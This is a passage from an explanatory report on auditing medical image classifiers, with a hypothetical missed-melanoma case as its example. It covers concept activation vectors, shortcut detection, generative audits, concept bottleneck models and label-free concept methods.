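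For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues built two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, using different image collections, and compared their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was about 0.08, even though each vector could pick out its concept reasonably well in new images from its own collection. This undermines the idea that a network contains one "chair" direction that any decent set of chair photographs would find. It does not prove that the final TCAV scores would have disagreed, because two vectors can point in different directions and still both raise the class score.

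The researchers suspect that differences between the collections were the cause. Dogs, for example, appeared in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. They advise using photographs that resemble the model's training data. That is sensible but difficult for an outsider, because the vendor may not disclose what the training data looked like. The hospital could at least repeat the audit with concept photographs from a second clinic and distrust any finding that does not reappear.

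#### Concepts that are harder than the diagnosis

An explanation such as "the model recognised a bedroom because it saw a bed" assumes that the model can recognise beds. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this assumption by training simple detectors for the concepts and comparing how well they recognised the concepts with how well the network recognised the classes. They used normalised average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks images containing a concept or class above images without it, adjusted for how common that concept or class is.

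| What the detector has to recognise | Median score |
|---|---|
| Everyday concepts, such as objects and textures | 7.6% |
| Scenes that those concepts are supposed to explain | 37.5% |
| Attributes of birds | 2.3% |
| Bird species that those attributes are supposed to explain | 65.9% |

"Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that best explained it all scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because developers had trained a whole network to recognise them, whereas each concept had only a linear classifier on top of features learned for another task. However, using features from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference, and TCAV also relies on linear classifiers. If the auditor's classifier finds melanomas far more reliably than it finds blue-white veils, she has reason to doubt that the model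 recognises melanomas by their veils. She can easily test and report how well each CAV detects its concept in photographs she held back.

#### Too many concepts to read

The methods that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined can use many concepts, up to 1,197 in one case. To find out how many concepts people can handle, they showed 125 crowd workers either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example images. The workers marked which concepts they could see in a photograph and then guessed which of four scenes the model had predicted.

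| Explanation | Concepts present that workers recognised | Correct guesses about the model | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | Not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Longer lists of concepts took more time and made people worse at spotting each concept, without helping them predict the model's output. Even the shortest list was barely better than a few examples. When the workers could choose, 82% preferred between 8 and 32 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should stay within 32, although their results hardly support going above 8 for this task. The concepts were household objects and the workers were not specialists, so the numbers may not apply to dermatologists, who would know more of the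 terms but would also have to make finer distinctions.

### Shortcuts that nobody thought to test

Like any method that works from a fixed list of concepts, TCAV can't reveal a ruler that nobody put on the list.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation by building faults into models on purpose. They used x-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had taken the bait, they defined a spurious score:

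spurious score = P(model outputs the class with the signal added, given that it did not without the signal)

The researchers classed a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. They then asked whether explanations could be used to tell faulty models from normal ones.

When the researchers included the tag or the stripes among the concepts they tested, TCAV revealed the model's reliance on them. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, as an unsuspecting auditor would, they found no significant difference between the concept scores of faulty and normal models. TCAV did produce fewer false alarms than saliency maps, which tended to highlight the tag even in models that did not rely on it.

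Real shortcuts can be just as hard to see as the blur. Adebayo and colleagues mention a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A dermatology model might similarly rely on a camera's colour settings.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model themselves. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Those who saw no explanation gave the faulty model a median of 4. With TCAV, the median was 3 for people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts and 2 for people who had. This last group was the only one that rejected the faulty model, but it also gave the normal model only a 3.

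*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, claiming that some post-hoc explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task. The disagreement is partly about measurement, because a statistical difference between two models' explanations helps an auditor only if she can recognise it, and she normally has no faultless copy of the model for comparison.

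The spurious score is itself a simple and useful audit. The auditor takes 200 photographs that the model labels "nevus", digitally adds a ruler to each, and counts how many the model now labels "melanoma". If 60 do change, the score is 0.30. She doesn't need access to the model's internals. But she has to think of testing rulers first, and a badly pasted ruler might change the output for reasons that a real one would not.

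### Tampering with the evidence

The failures described so far were unintentional. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, show that someone can also deliberately produce a false result by slightly altering the concept photographs, without changing the model.

Their attack looks for a small change δ to each concept photograph that moves its features towards a point μ of the attacker's choosing:

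δ = the change, no larger than ε for any pixel value, that minimises ‖f(x + δ) − μ‖

The double bars measure the distance between the altered photograph's features and μ. The limit in the experiments was 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, small enough for a person to overlook. If μ is the average of unrelated pictures, the concept loses its meaning for the network. After such an attack, stripes no longer seemed to matter for recognising zebras. If μ is the average for another concept, the altered photographs take on that concept's apparent importance. In this way Brown and Kvinge made pictures of corgis appear important for recognising honeycombs.

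The significance test offers little protection, because it varies the random photographs and leaves the poisoned ones in place. Brown and Kvinge used 70 different random sets to check that their results did not depend on the choice of set. The attacker does not need the audited model, because changes calculated for one network also hid the stripes from TCAV on two networks with different designs. The strength of the effect varied by class, concept and layer, so an auditor who tests several layers may notice something odd. *Concept activation vectors* presents another attack, which targets the contrast images.

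A vendor could therefore hide a problem by supplying misleading example sets for "ruler" and "pigment network". To prevent this, the hospital should collect both sets of photographs itself. It should also keep the exact files so that another expert can repeat the audit if the case reaches a tribunal.

### Letting the concepts come from the data

If the auditor's list of concepts is the weak point, she can try methods that don't need one. Automated concept-based explanation (ACE) cuts images of a class into patches, groups patches that produce similar features, and runs TCAV on each group. A person then decides what the patches in each group have in common. Other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, take candidate concepts from the model's own features.

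Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, tried ACE on networks that read microscope images of skin tissue. Like Adebayo and colleagues, they planted faults. In the simplest case, they drew a small red square in the corner of every image of cancerous tissue. The network reached 100% balanced accuracy on test images marked the same way. Without being given a list of candidate concepts, ACE found four significant ones for cancer, including one made up of patches showing the red square.

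Subtler faults were harder to identify. In another experiment, the melanoma images came from one collection and the images of other tumours from a second, with different staining and scanning. The network again scored 100%. ACE returned a single significant concept, whose patches shared no obvious shape or texture. The researchers identified the fault after tracing all the patches to one collection. An auditor could do the same only if the images came with a record of their origin.

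They also trained a network without images of one layer of healthy skin. A sound network had four significant concepts for cancer and one for healthy tissue, while the faulty network had one and five. That reversal is suspicious because pathologists diagnose cancer by its signs, and finding healthy tissue does not rule it out. But a network trained with too few tumour images produced a very similar chart, so the chart could not show which fault was present.

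Most of the concepts in these experiments had a TCAV score of exactly 1, with no variation across 100 runs. One had a score of 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.29, which would result if 91 runs scored 1 and nine scored 0. The team took the features from a layer close to the output, where scores tend to be either 0 or 1 for the reason given above. Such scores can show which class a concept supports, but they can't rank the concepts by importance.

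Sauter and colleagues consider ACE valid for discovering biases, except those that depend on location. ACE crops its patches, so a user can't see where in the image they came from. The researchers left out a location experiment for that reason and recommend using heat maps alongside ACE. They also said the charts seemed unintuitive from a clinical point of view. Since they had planted the faults themselves, they knew what to look for. Participants in Adebayo's study who lacked that knowledge did much worse, though they used a different method.

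ACE fills the area around each patch with grey, and the networks at first reacted to the outline of the patch as if it were a sign of cancer. The researchers solved this by training the networks on images with random grey rectangles, but a hospital auditing a vendor's finished model can't retrain it.

### Dermatology audits with words and altered images

*Transparent medical image AI via an image–text foundation model grounded in medical literature* (Kim, Gadgil, DeGrave and colleagues, 2024) introduced MONET, a model that lets an auditor describe a concept in words instead of collecting photographs of it. Its developers trained it on 105,550 dermatological images paired with text from the medical literature. Given a photograph and a phrase such as "blue-white veil", MONET scores how well the two match. Dermatologists verified that its annotations were accurate, and the annotations were competitive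 with those of models trained on expert concept labels.

An auditor can use such scores to compare the photographs that a classifier gets right with those it gets wrong. If rulers are much more common among the false alarms, they may be contributing to the errors. Testing another phrase takes almost no extra work, so she can test many, but only those she thinks to list. The comparison also shows only a correlation. Clinics may lay rulers beside difficult moles, in which case the classifier could be failing because the moles are difficult.

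DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) addressed the causal question in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, which examined five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from lookalikes. For a given photograph, an image generator produced a similar one that changed the classifier's prediction, and dermatologists described the differences. These counterfactual images showed that the classifiers relied on features dermatologists also use, such as patterns of pigment in the lesion, as well as undesirable ones, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

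This nearly supplies the second mole that differs from the first in only one respect, and nobody had to name colour balance in advance. However, the generator can change several things at once. If the border and the colour shift together, the dermatologists can describe both changes but can't tell which one changed the prediction. The auditor would then have to alter the colour balance alone.

### Audits without any photographs

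Two recent systems also remove the need for the auditor's photographs. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to fill in blanks in a sentence and an image generator to draw the result. The classifier scores the drawing for the class under audit, and the system uses the classifier's gradients to adjust the language model's input until the drawings score highly. A second model then compares captions of the high-scoring drawings and writes a report on what they share. For example, if the highest-scoring drawings for "melanoma" kept including rulers, the report should mention the rulers.

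The paper claims better results than earlier methods on public collections of everyday objects, birds and faces. In a study, 100 crowd workers rated DEXTER's images closer in meaning and context to the regions the classifier had used, while an older system did better on shape, texture and colour. That is a drawback for dermatology, since many signs of melanoma are shapes, textures and colours.

DEXTER needs gradients, and an outside auditor may not get them. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, designed a successor that uses only the probabilities a classifier outputs. At each round *t*, an image generator draws a picture from a short description, and the classifier returns its probability for the class, s(t). The system then calculates two quantities:

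trend = s(t) − (running average of earlier scores)

intensity = max(0, target − s(t))

The trend shows whether the latest description was an improvement, and the intensity shows how much improvement is still needed. The system translates both into plain instructions. One language model uses these to suggest edits, and another rewrites the description in at most 20 words. Suppose "a brown mole on pale skin" scores 0.35 for melanoma, and adding "beside a ruler" raises the score to 0.80. The system would keep "ruler" among its successful terms and list it at the end.

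Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on everyday objects, birds and faces, and report that it was competitive with methods that look inside the model. Its descriptions helped to reveal known shortcuts in the bird and face collections, such as water behind waterbirds. The tests did not include medical images. An image generator that has seen few dermatoscopic photographs may draw pigment networks poorly, and the search would then favour features that are easier to draw, such as rulers. The method might therefore be better at catching crude shortcuts than at confirming that a model uses proper clinical signs. Its results also concern generated images, so the auditor should add and remove the suspected feature in real photographs before she reports it.

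### What the vendor has to provide

Many commercial systems are available only as an online service that accepts a photograph and returns an answer, so most of these methods cannot be used on them.

| Method | Access to the model | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Features at a chosen layer, and gradients | Photographs of each concept, contrast photographs, photographs of the class |
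| Concept erasure | Features, and a way to run the rest of the network on altered ones | A direction for each concept |
| ACE | Features and gradients, from a model trained to tolerate grey areas | Photographs of the class, and an expert to interpret the patches |
| MONET | Outputs | Photographs with confirmed diagnoses, and a list of phrases |
| Counterfactual images | Outputs, and usually gradients to train the generator | Many photographs, and dermatologists |
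| DEXTER | Gradients | An image generator and language models |
| UNBOX | Output probabilities | An image generator and language models |
| Adding a suspected feature | Output labels | Photographs, and a suspect |

The difference between probabilities and labels is easy to overlook in a contract. If the service returns "nevus, 82%", UNBOX can detect small improvements and build on them, but if it returns only "nevus", UNBOX can't detect any improvement until the label changes.

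A hospital has the most bargaining power before it buys. It could ask for a copy of the model under a confidentiality agreement, which would allow every audit in the table except ACE on a model that was not trained for it. A vendor that refuses could still run the hospital's photographs through the model and return the features and gradients, which are enough for TCAV. The hospital would then be relying on the vendor it is auditing for the numbers, but it can check at least some of them by sending the same photographs through the ordinary service and comparing the outputs.

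The hospital should also ask for the model's version number and notice of every update. A CAV is defined in one network's feature space, so the auditor has to fit it again after retraining, and an old TCAV score is evidence only about the old model. If the missed melanoma comes before the tribunal two years later, any test of the model will have to use the version that was running when the melanoma was missed.

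## Building a model that decides through named concepts

The doctor who reviewed the retina model wanted it to give one sign less weight when grading mild disease, but an audit of a finished model did not let her change it. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), each sign has its own score and, in the simplest design, each score has its own weight. A doctor can correct a score for one patient, and a developer can change a weight for all patients. However, the original design requires someone to label those signs in the training images.

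### From image to concepts to class

A CBM consists of two functions. The concept detector, g, turns an image x into a list of concept scores, c = g(x), and the predictor, f, turns that list into the output, y = f(c). The predictor never receives the image, so two moles with identical scores always get the same output. Koh and colleagues made CBMs out of ordinary networks by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept, then adding a training penalty that grew as a unit's value moved away from its concept's label.

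Here is an invented melanoma model with three concepts:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular pigment network | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Symmetry | 0.7 | −1.5 | −1.05 |
| Constant (bias) | | | −1.00 |
| Sum | | | 0.35 |

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−sum)), turns 0.35 into a melanoma probability of about 0.59. Suppose a dermatologist sees an obvious veil on the mole and changes the veil's value from 0.2 to 1.0. The veil now contributes 3.00, which raises the sum to 2.75 and the probability to about 0.94. This change is called an intervention, and it doesn't require retraining the model.

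An intervention changes a concept's score in the model without changing the patient's condition. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score can still improve the predicted grade, although making a healthy knee swell would not give it arthritis. The veil's weight of 3.0 likewise reflects how veils and melanomas occurred together in the training photographs, taking into account the other concepts on the list, and does not measure any causal effect of veils.

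### Three ways to train the two parts

Training needs a loss, a number that grows with the size of a mistake. For a yes-or-no concept, developers commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. If a veil is labelled as present, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61. L_C is the loss for the concepts, summed over the whole list, and L_Y is the loss for the final output. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of minimising both losses over the training images.

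In independent training, the two parts never meet until the model is in use:

g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c)

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y)

Here c stands for the labels that people supplied. The predictor is trained on these labels, so a dermatologist who enters 1.0 for a veil is giving it the kind of input it was trained on. In ordinary use, however, it receives the detector's scores, which may be around 0.6 where the label would be 1.

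Sequential training produces the same detector, but the predictor learns from that detector's scores:

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

If the detector usually gives clear veils 0.6, the predictor can learn to treat 0.6 as strong evidence. A corrected value of 1.0 may then lie outside the range it was trained on. Knab and colleagues add that users may not know what values the detector usually produces, so the effect of a correction can surprise them.

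Joint training adjusts both parts at once:

f and g together minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)]

The developers choose λ, which sets how much a concept mistake matters relative to a wrong diagnosis. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer has as many units as there are concepts. A very large λ amounts to sequential training. At intermediate values, the final loss also shapes the detector, which can make the model more accurate. But the unit labelled "veil" may start to respond to other features that help separate melanomas from nevi, which is one source of leakage.

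A dermatologist would see the same kind of list from all three models, so a hospital has to ask the vendor which training regime it used and, if training was joint, what λ was.

### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues ran their 2020 experiments on two datasets. The Osteoarthritis Initiative supplied 36,369 knee x-rays from 4,172 patients. The model had to predict ten concepts that radiologists had also graded, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and use them to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. The other dataset held 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and its concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

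The error for the knees is the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error), so 0.42 means the predictions were typically off by a little under half a grade.

| Model | Error in knee grade | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network with the same layers | 0.441 | 17.5% |

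The paper calls these results comparable overall. That is fair for the knees, where the CBMs did at least as well as the ordinary network, but generous for the birds, where the independent CBM made over a third more mistakes. The joint CBM closed most of that gap, using the weakest setting the researchers chose for tying scores to labels (λ = 0.01, compared with 1 for the knees).

The CBMs got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong. Linear classifiers fitted afterwards to the ordinary network's features, the technique behind concept activation vectors, got 9% wrong. A hospital that already knows which signs its doctors care about will probably get more accurate scores for those signs from a model trained on them.

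#### What corrections achieved

In the intervention experiments, the researchers simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted scores with the recorded labels, starting with the concept whose correction had helped most on separate data. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as everything about wing colour, and had to correct several groups before accuracy improved much. They picked the groups at random, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird being classified.

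The independent CBM benefited most from corrections in both tasks, as its training would suggest. But for a joint knee model trained with λ at only 0.01, replacing the model's scores with the true ones slightly increased the error, so a doctor could correct every wrong score and get a worse answer.

Koh and colleagues describe the bird results as optimistic. Their simulated expert never erred, and they had used majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes. A correction therefore supplied the species' typical attributes, even if the individual bird looked different. The knee labels came from real readings, but a single radiologist did most of them.

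Rare signs are another concern. The researchers dropped eight knee concepts that were absent from at least 95% of the training data, because the detector could not learn them and including them made the grades less accurate. In dermatology, a rare sign may be the one that identifies a melanoma.

#### Changing the background

The bottleneck also gave some protection against shortcuts, such as identifying a bird by its background. The researchers cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each species had one type of background in training, and the researchers shuffled these for the test, so a robin might appear against the sky in training and on grass in the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test birds wrong, and the CBMs got between 48% and 50% wrong.

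Their explanation is that many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the detector is trained on it against many backgrounds and is less likely to link it with any one of them. There is less of this variety when moles are sorted into only two classes. If irregular networks appear mostly in melanomas, and clinics mostly put rulers beside melanomas, the detector can associate the ruler with "irregular network". Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to make a model more robust.

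### Locating a mistake

If the hospital saved the concept scores for the missed melanoma, an expert can look at the photograph, replace the scores with her own and repeat the calculation. Suppose the invented model had scored the irregular network at 0.1, the veil at 0.1 and symmetry at 0.9. The sum is −1.85 and the probability of melanoma is 14%, so the model output "nevus". The expert sees an irregular network, no veil and an asymmetrical mole, so she enters 1, 0 and 0. The sum becomes 1.0 and the probability 73%. The detector scored the concepts wrongly, and with correct scores the predictor would have flagged the melanoma.

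Now suppose she agrees that the mole is symmetrical and enters 1, 0 and 1. The sum is −0.5 and the probability of melanoma is 38%, so the model still outputs "nevus". A tribunal might focus on the score for the pigment network, which was plainly wrong, but correcting it would not have changed the output. In that case the fault lies in the weights, or in a list of concepts too short to distinguish this melanoma from a nevus.

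Developers need better training images or labels to fix a detector that misses irregular networks, but they may be able to fix bad weights by replacing only the predictor. Knab and colleagues count this separation of detector and predictor among the main advantages of CBMs, because developers can repair one component without retraining everything.

A dermatologist can use the same structure before any harm occurs. She can replace a symmetry score she disputes and see whether the prediction changes, rather than rejecting "nevus, 86%" as a whole. The hospital should log the original score, the replacement and the name of whoever entered it. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether a high probability of melanoma came from the model or the dermatologist, or whether she changed scores until she got the answer she already had in mind.

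Knab and colleagues observe that in many CBMs a score of zero can mean weak evidence for a concept, definite absence or no information. If hair covers half the mole and a dermatologist enters 0 for the veil because she can't see one, the predictor may treat the veil as definitely absent.

*Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (Hou, Liu et al., 2024), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes built-in explanations as faithful because they directly reflect how a model decides. In a concept bottleneck model, this is true only of the step from concept scores to diagnosis.

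Even that step is readable only if the predictor is simple. The knee model used a small three-layer network, so it had no single weight for bone spurs. When the researchers replaced it with a linear predictor, which has readable weights, corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

### When the list is too short

A list of concepts is complete if the image adds nothing to what the concepts already reveal about the diagnosis:

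P(y | c, x) = P(y | c)

Suppose 100 moles have the same concept values, but 60 are melanomas and 40 are nevi. The predictor has to give them all the same output, so it will get at least 40 wrong, however well the developers train it. An ordinary network might separate them by some feature of the photographs that is not on the list of concepts.

The 2020 experiments were favourable to CBMs in this respect. Radiologists use the ten knee concepts to assign the grade, so the list comes close to defining it. The majority vote gave each bird species a fixed set of attributes. Melanoma is different because a pathologist confirms it by examining tissue under a microscope, and the signs visible on the skin may not be enough to identify it.

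When a list is complete, the bottleneck can even help. In a simplified linear case, where the output depends on the image only through the concepts, Koh and colleagues compared how far an independent CBM and a standard model exceed the smallest possible error. As the number of training examples grows,

(excess error of the CBM) / (excess error of the standard model) ≤ [(k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

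Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input values, and σ_C² and σ_Y² are the amounts of random noise in the concepts and the output. With 10 concepts, 500 inputs, σ_Y² = 4 and σ_C² = 1, the ratio is at most 0.22. The CBM benefits because it is trained on labels for the few quantities that matter. Real networks are not linear, but the knee results showed a similar benefit. A sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard model trained on all of it.

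An incomplete list of concepts can be extended, but each added concept needs labels, and Knab and colleagues warn that very large lists tend to contain redundant concepts. Developers have therefore looked for ways to let models also use information that has no name.

#### A path around the concepts

A residual connection, or side channel, carries information from the image to the output without passing through the concepts. In the invented model, it would add a term r(x) to the sum:

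sum = 2.0 × network + 3.0 × veil − 1.5 × symmetry − 1.0 + r(x)

If r(x) is −2.0 for the mole in the first example, the sum falls from 0.35 to −1.65 and the probability from 59% to 16%. The named concepts alone would predict melanoma, but r(x) reverses the prediction, and the dermatologist can't dispute r(x) because it doesn't stand for a named concept. Corrections also become unreliable. Koh and colleagues note that a side channel may also carry information about a listed concept, so overwriting the veil score might remove only part of the veil's influence.

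If a vendor offers such a model, the hospital should have the vendor display the residual on its own line and ask how often it changes the diagnosis. A residual that changes 1 diagnosis in 200 is tolerable if someone reviews those cases, but if it changes 1 in 5, the concept scores are a poor account of how the model works.

#### Concepts as lists of numbers

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, report that adding unnamed units to the bottleneck seriously weakens interventions. In their alternative, each concept keeps its name but gets a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of a single score. For each concept, the network computes one embedding for "present", c⁺, and one for "absent", c⁻. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and mixes the two:

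embedding = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

Suppose the veil has p = 0.2, c⁺ = (2.0, 0.5) and c⁻ = (0.2, 1.0). The predictor receives 0.2 × (2.0, 0.5) + 0.8 × (0.2, 1.0) = (0.56, 0.90). If the dermatologist says a veil is present, p becomes 1 and the predictor receives (2.0, 0.5). During training, the developers randomly replace some estimated probabilities with the true labels so the predictor learns to handle corrections.

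Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the design on the bird photographs and on a celebrity-face task that deliberately provided too few concepts, six for 256 classes. Six yes-or-no answers have only 64 combinations, so a predictor given nothing else could be right at most a quarter of the time if the classes were equally common. They claim that the design is at least as accurate as ordinary networks and that corrections help it more than they help standard CBMs.

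Those advantages matter to a doctor who wants a better answer. They are less useful to a tribunal, because the network computes both embeddings from the photograph. Two moles can therefore have the same corrected concepts and still get different diagnoses, which is impossible in a plain CBM. A dermatologist cannot check what an embedding captures beyond the label "blue-white veil", because it has no name, yet the paper counts it as a strength that the embeddings capture meaning "including and beyond their ground truth labels". The unexplained path from photograph to diagnosis now runs through the concepts themselves, where it is harder to see than in a separate residual.

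### Appendicitis and fetal ultrasound

Marcinkevičs, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis*, applied CBMs to suspected appendicitis in children. Earlier decision aids had mostly not used abdominal ultrasound, although it is non-invasive and widely available. Their models use it to predict the diagnosis, management and severity through concepts that a clinician can inspect and change. They hope such support could reduce the number of non-critical operations.

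The three predictions need different explanations when they are wrong. Later findings can contradict a diagnosis. But doctors choose how to manage a patient, so a model that learns management from past cases also learns their habits. A surgeon who disagrees with a management prediction may accept every concept score but dispute the practice the developers trained the model on.

*I saw, I conceived, I concluded* (Lin, Feragen and colleagues, 2022) tests in more detail how much performance a model loses by deciding through concepts. It used 2,666 ultrasound images of the fetal head, abdomen and thigh bone and of the mother's cervix. The model had to identify the body part and decide whether the image was a standard plane, which makes eight classes. Sonographers measure a fetus on standard planes, which are views that meet set criteria. For the thigh bone, both ends must be clearly visible,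 the bone must lie at less than 45 degrees to the horizontal and fill more than half the image, and the measurement markers must be in the right place.

Their CBM has three stages. One network outlines the relevant structures, another uses the outlined areas to score 27 properties, such as angle and symmetry, and a predictor uses the scores to predict a class. They trained the stages independently to prevent leakage and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

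| Model | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Yes-or-no concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network of the same design | 88.2% | 58.8% | Not applicable |
| Plain CBM | 86.7% | 59.2% | 75.8% |
| Three-stage CBM | 88.6% | 66.5% | 99.2% |

The difference in overall accuracy between the three-stage CBM and the ordinary network is within the variation between divisions. The gain in balanced accuracy is much larger, and it matters here because some classes were rare. The collection had 687 standard planes of the cervix but only 65 of the head. Using concepts did reduce performance, though. A version that predicted the class directly from the outlines reached 89.9% overall accuracy and 63.1% balanced accuracy.

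To check whether the scores depended on the anatomy, Lin and colleagues digitally painted over single organs. The quality score for a missing organ should be zero. For the umbilical vein, it averaged 0.15 in the plain CBM and 0.02 in the three-stage one. For the stomach bubble, both models failed badly, averaging 0.68 and 0.54.

Users can correct the outlines as well as the properties. Perfect outlines raised overall accuracy only to about 89%, since the model's outlines were already good. Correcting the properties helped this model more than it helped the plain CBM. In pilot tests, clinicians found the outlines useful for quick decisions and the properties much easier to correct. However, they could not interpret the predictor's last step because it has a hidden layer of 1,024 units, so a sonographer who contests the angle score still can't look up how much the angle counted toward the decision.

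Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, later developed a modified version and evaluated it with users at several institutions. Its concepts serve as feedback on how to improve the image, which suits ultrasound particularly well because a sonographer who learns that the angle is wrong can move the probe and try again. A dermatologist can't use a concept such as a mole's symmetry this way, because it describes the mole itself.

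All of this depended on extensive expert labelling. For the 2022 model, one fetal medicine specialist outlined the structures and annotated the properties in every image, two more experts checked a selection, and a panel discussed the images they strongly disagreed on. A dermatology department that wanted a similar model for moles would have to find specialists willing to do the same for thousands of photographs.

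## Obtaining concepts without expert labels

Expert labels make a concept bottleneck model (CBM) much more expensive to build, so the developers of most recent CBMs let other AI models choose the concepts, label the images, or both. But a tribunal may then find that no person decided whether a training photograph showed a blue-white veil.

### Concepts from a language model

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) introduced a widely copied recipe that starts from a finished backbone:

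1. A language model proposes concepts, and filters remove unsuitable ones.
2. The backbone turns each training image into features, and a vision-language model scores how well the image matches each concept.
3. The developers train a layer to turn the features into concept scores.
4. They train a final layer, in which most weights are zero, to predict the class from those scores.

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) reports that in the original version, GPT-3 generated the concepts by describing each class. The scores in step 2 come from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. CLIP turns a photograph and a phrase into one vector each, and the cosine similarity between the vectors measures how well the phrase matches the photograph.

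*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies a similar method to chest x-rays that may show a collapsed lung. GPT-4o proposed the concepts. The researchers discarded any that were longer than 50 characters, any whose similarity to a class name or another concept exceeded 0.9, and any whose best match among the training x-rays was below 0.2. A medical version of CLIP then scored every x-ray for each remaining concept, and a clustering algorithm split the scores into a high group ("present") and a low group ("absent"). Because the algorithm always produces two groups, a concept that passes the filters but appears in none of the x-rays will still be labeled "present" in some of them.

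For everyday subjects, language models can supply useful concepts. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) describes LaBo, which takes its concepts from GPT-3. Across 11 image collections, LaBo was on average 1.5% more accurate than a linear probe, a linear classifier that uses the backbone's features directly. The advantage was clearest with few training images. In a later comparison with full training sets, reported in *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026), LaBo averaged 85.7% accuracy and the linear probe 87.4%.

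Srivastava, Yan and Weng's VLG-CBM (2024) replaces CLIP with an object detector that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes. The original version searches for each concept only in images of classes expected to have it. De Santis, Tong and colleagues object in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) that the resulting labels reveal the class. For example, if the labels mark veils only in melanomas, learning to detect a veil is almost the same as learning to detect melanoma.

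#### Signs that no photograph can show

For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that language models often proposed concepts that are not visible, such as "warm to the touch", or not in the data, such as "medical report". Language models draw on written descriptions of a disease, which include what doctors feel by touch and read in files. If such a concept passes the filters, the CBM scores it like any other. A dermatologist who reads "warm to the touch 0.8" might reasonably think that someone had measured it.

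*Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared a label-free CBM with an ordinary one on breast scans. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion, so guessing scores 50%. On ultrasound images, the label-free CBM scored 60.0% and the ordinary CBM 84.8%. On mammograms, they scored 70.0% and 79.6%. The label-free CBM did better on birds, identifying 74.3% of the species correctly, compared with 62.9% for the ordinary one.

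Poor concept names can't be the whole explanation, because Harmanani and colleagues also tried the label-free method with curated concepts and reported whichever version did best. The scoring of the images is probably at fault too. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2025) tested this scoring on PH2, a collection of 200 dermatoscopic photographs with expert labels for eight clinical concepts. The F1 score is high only if a model finds most of the concepts present and raises few false alarms. Four vision-language models with no further training had F1 scores between 24.8% and 43.8%, while a model trained on the expert labels scored 75.4%.

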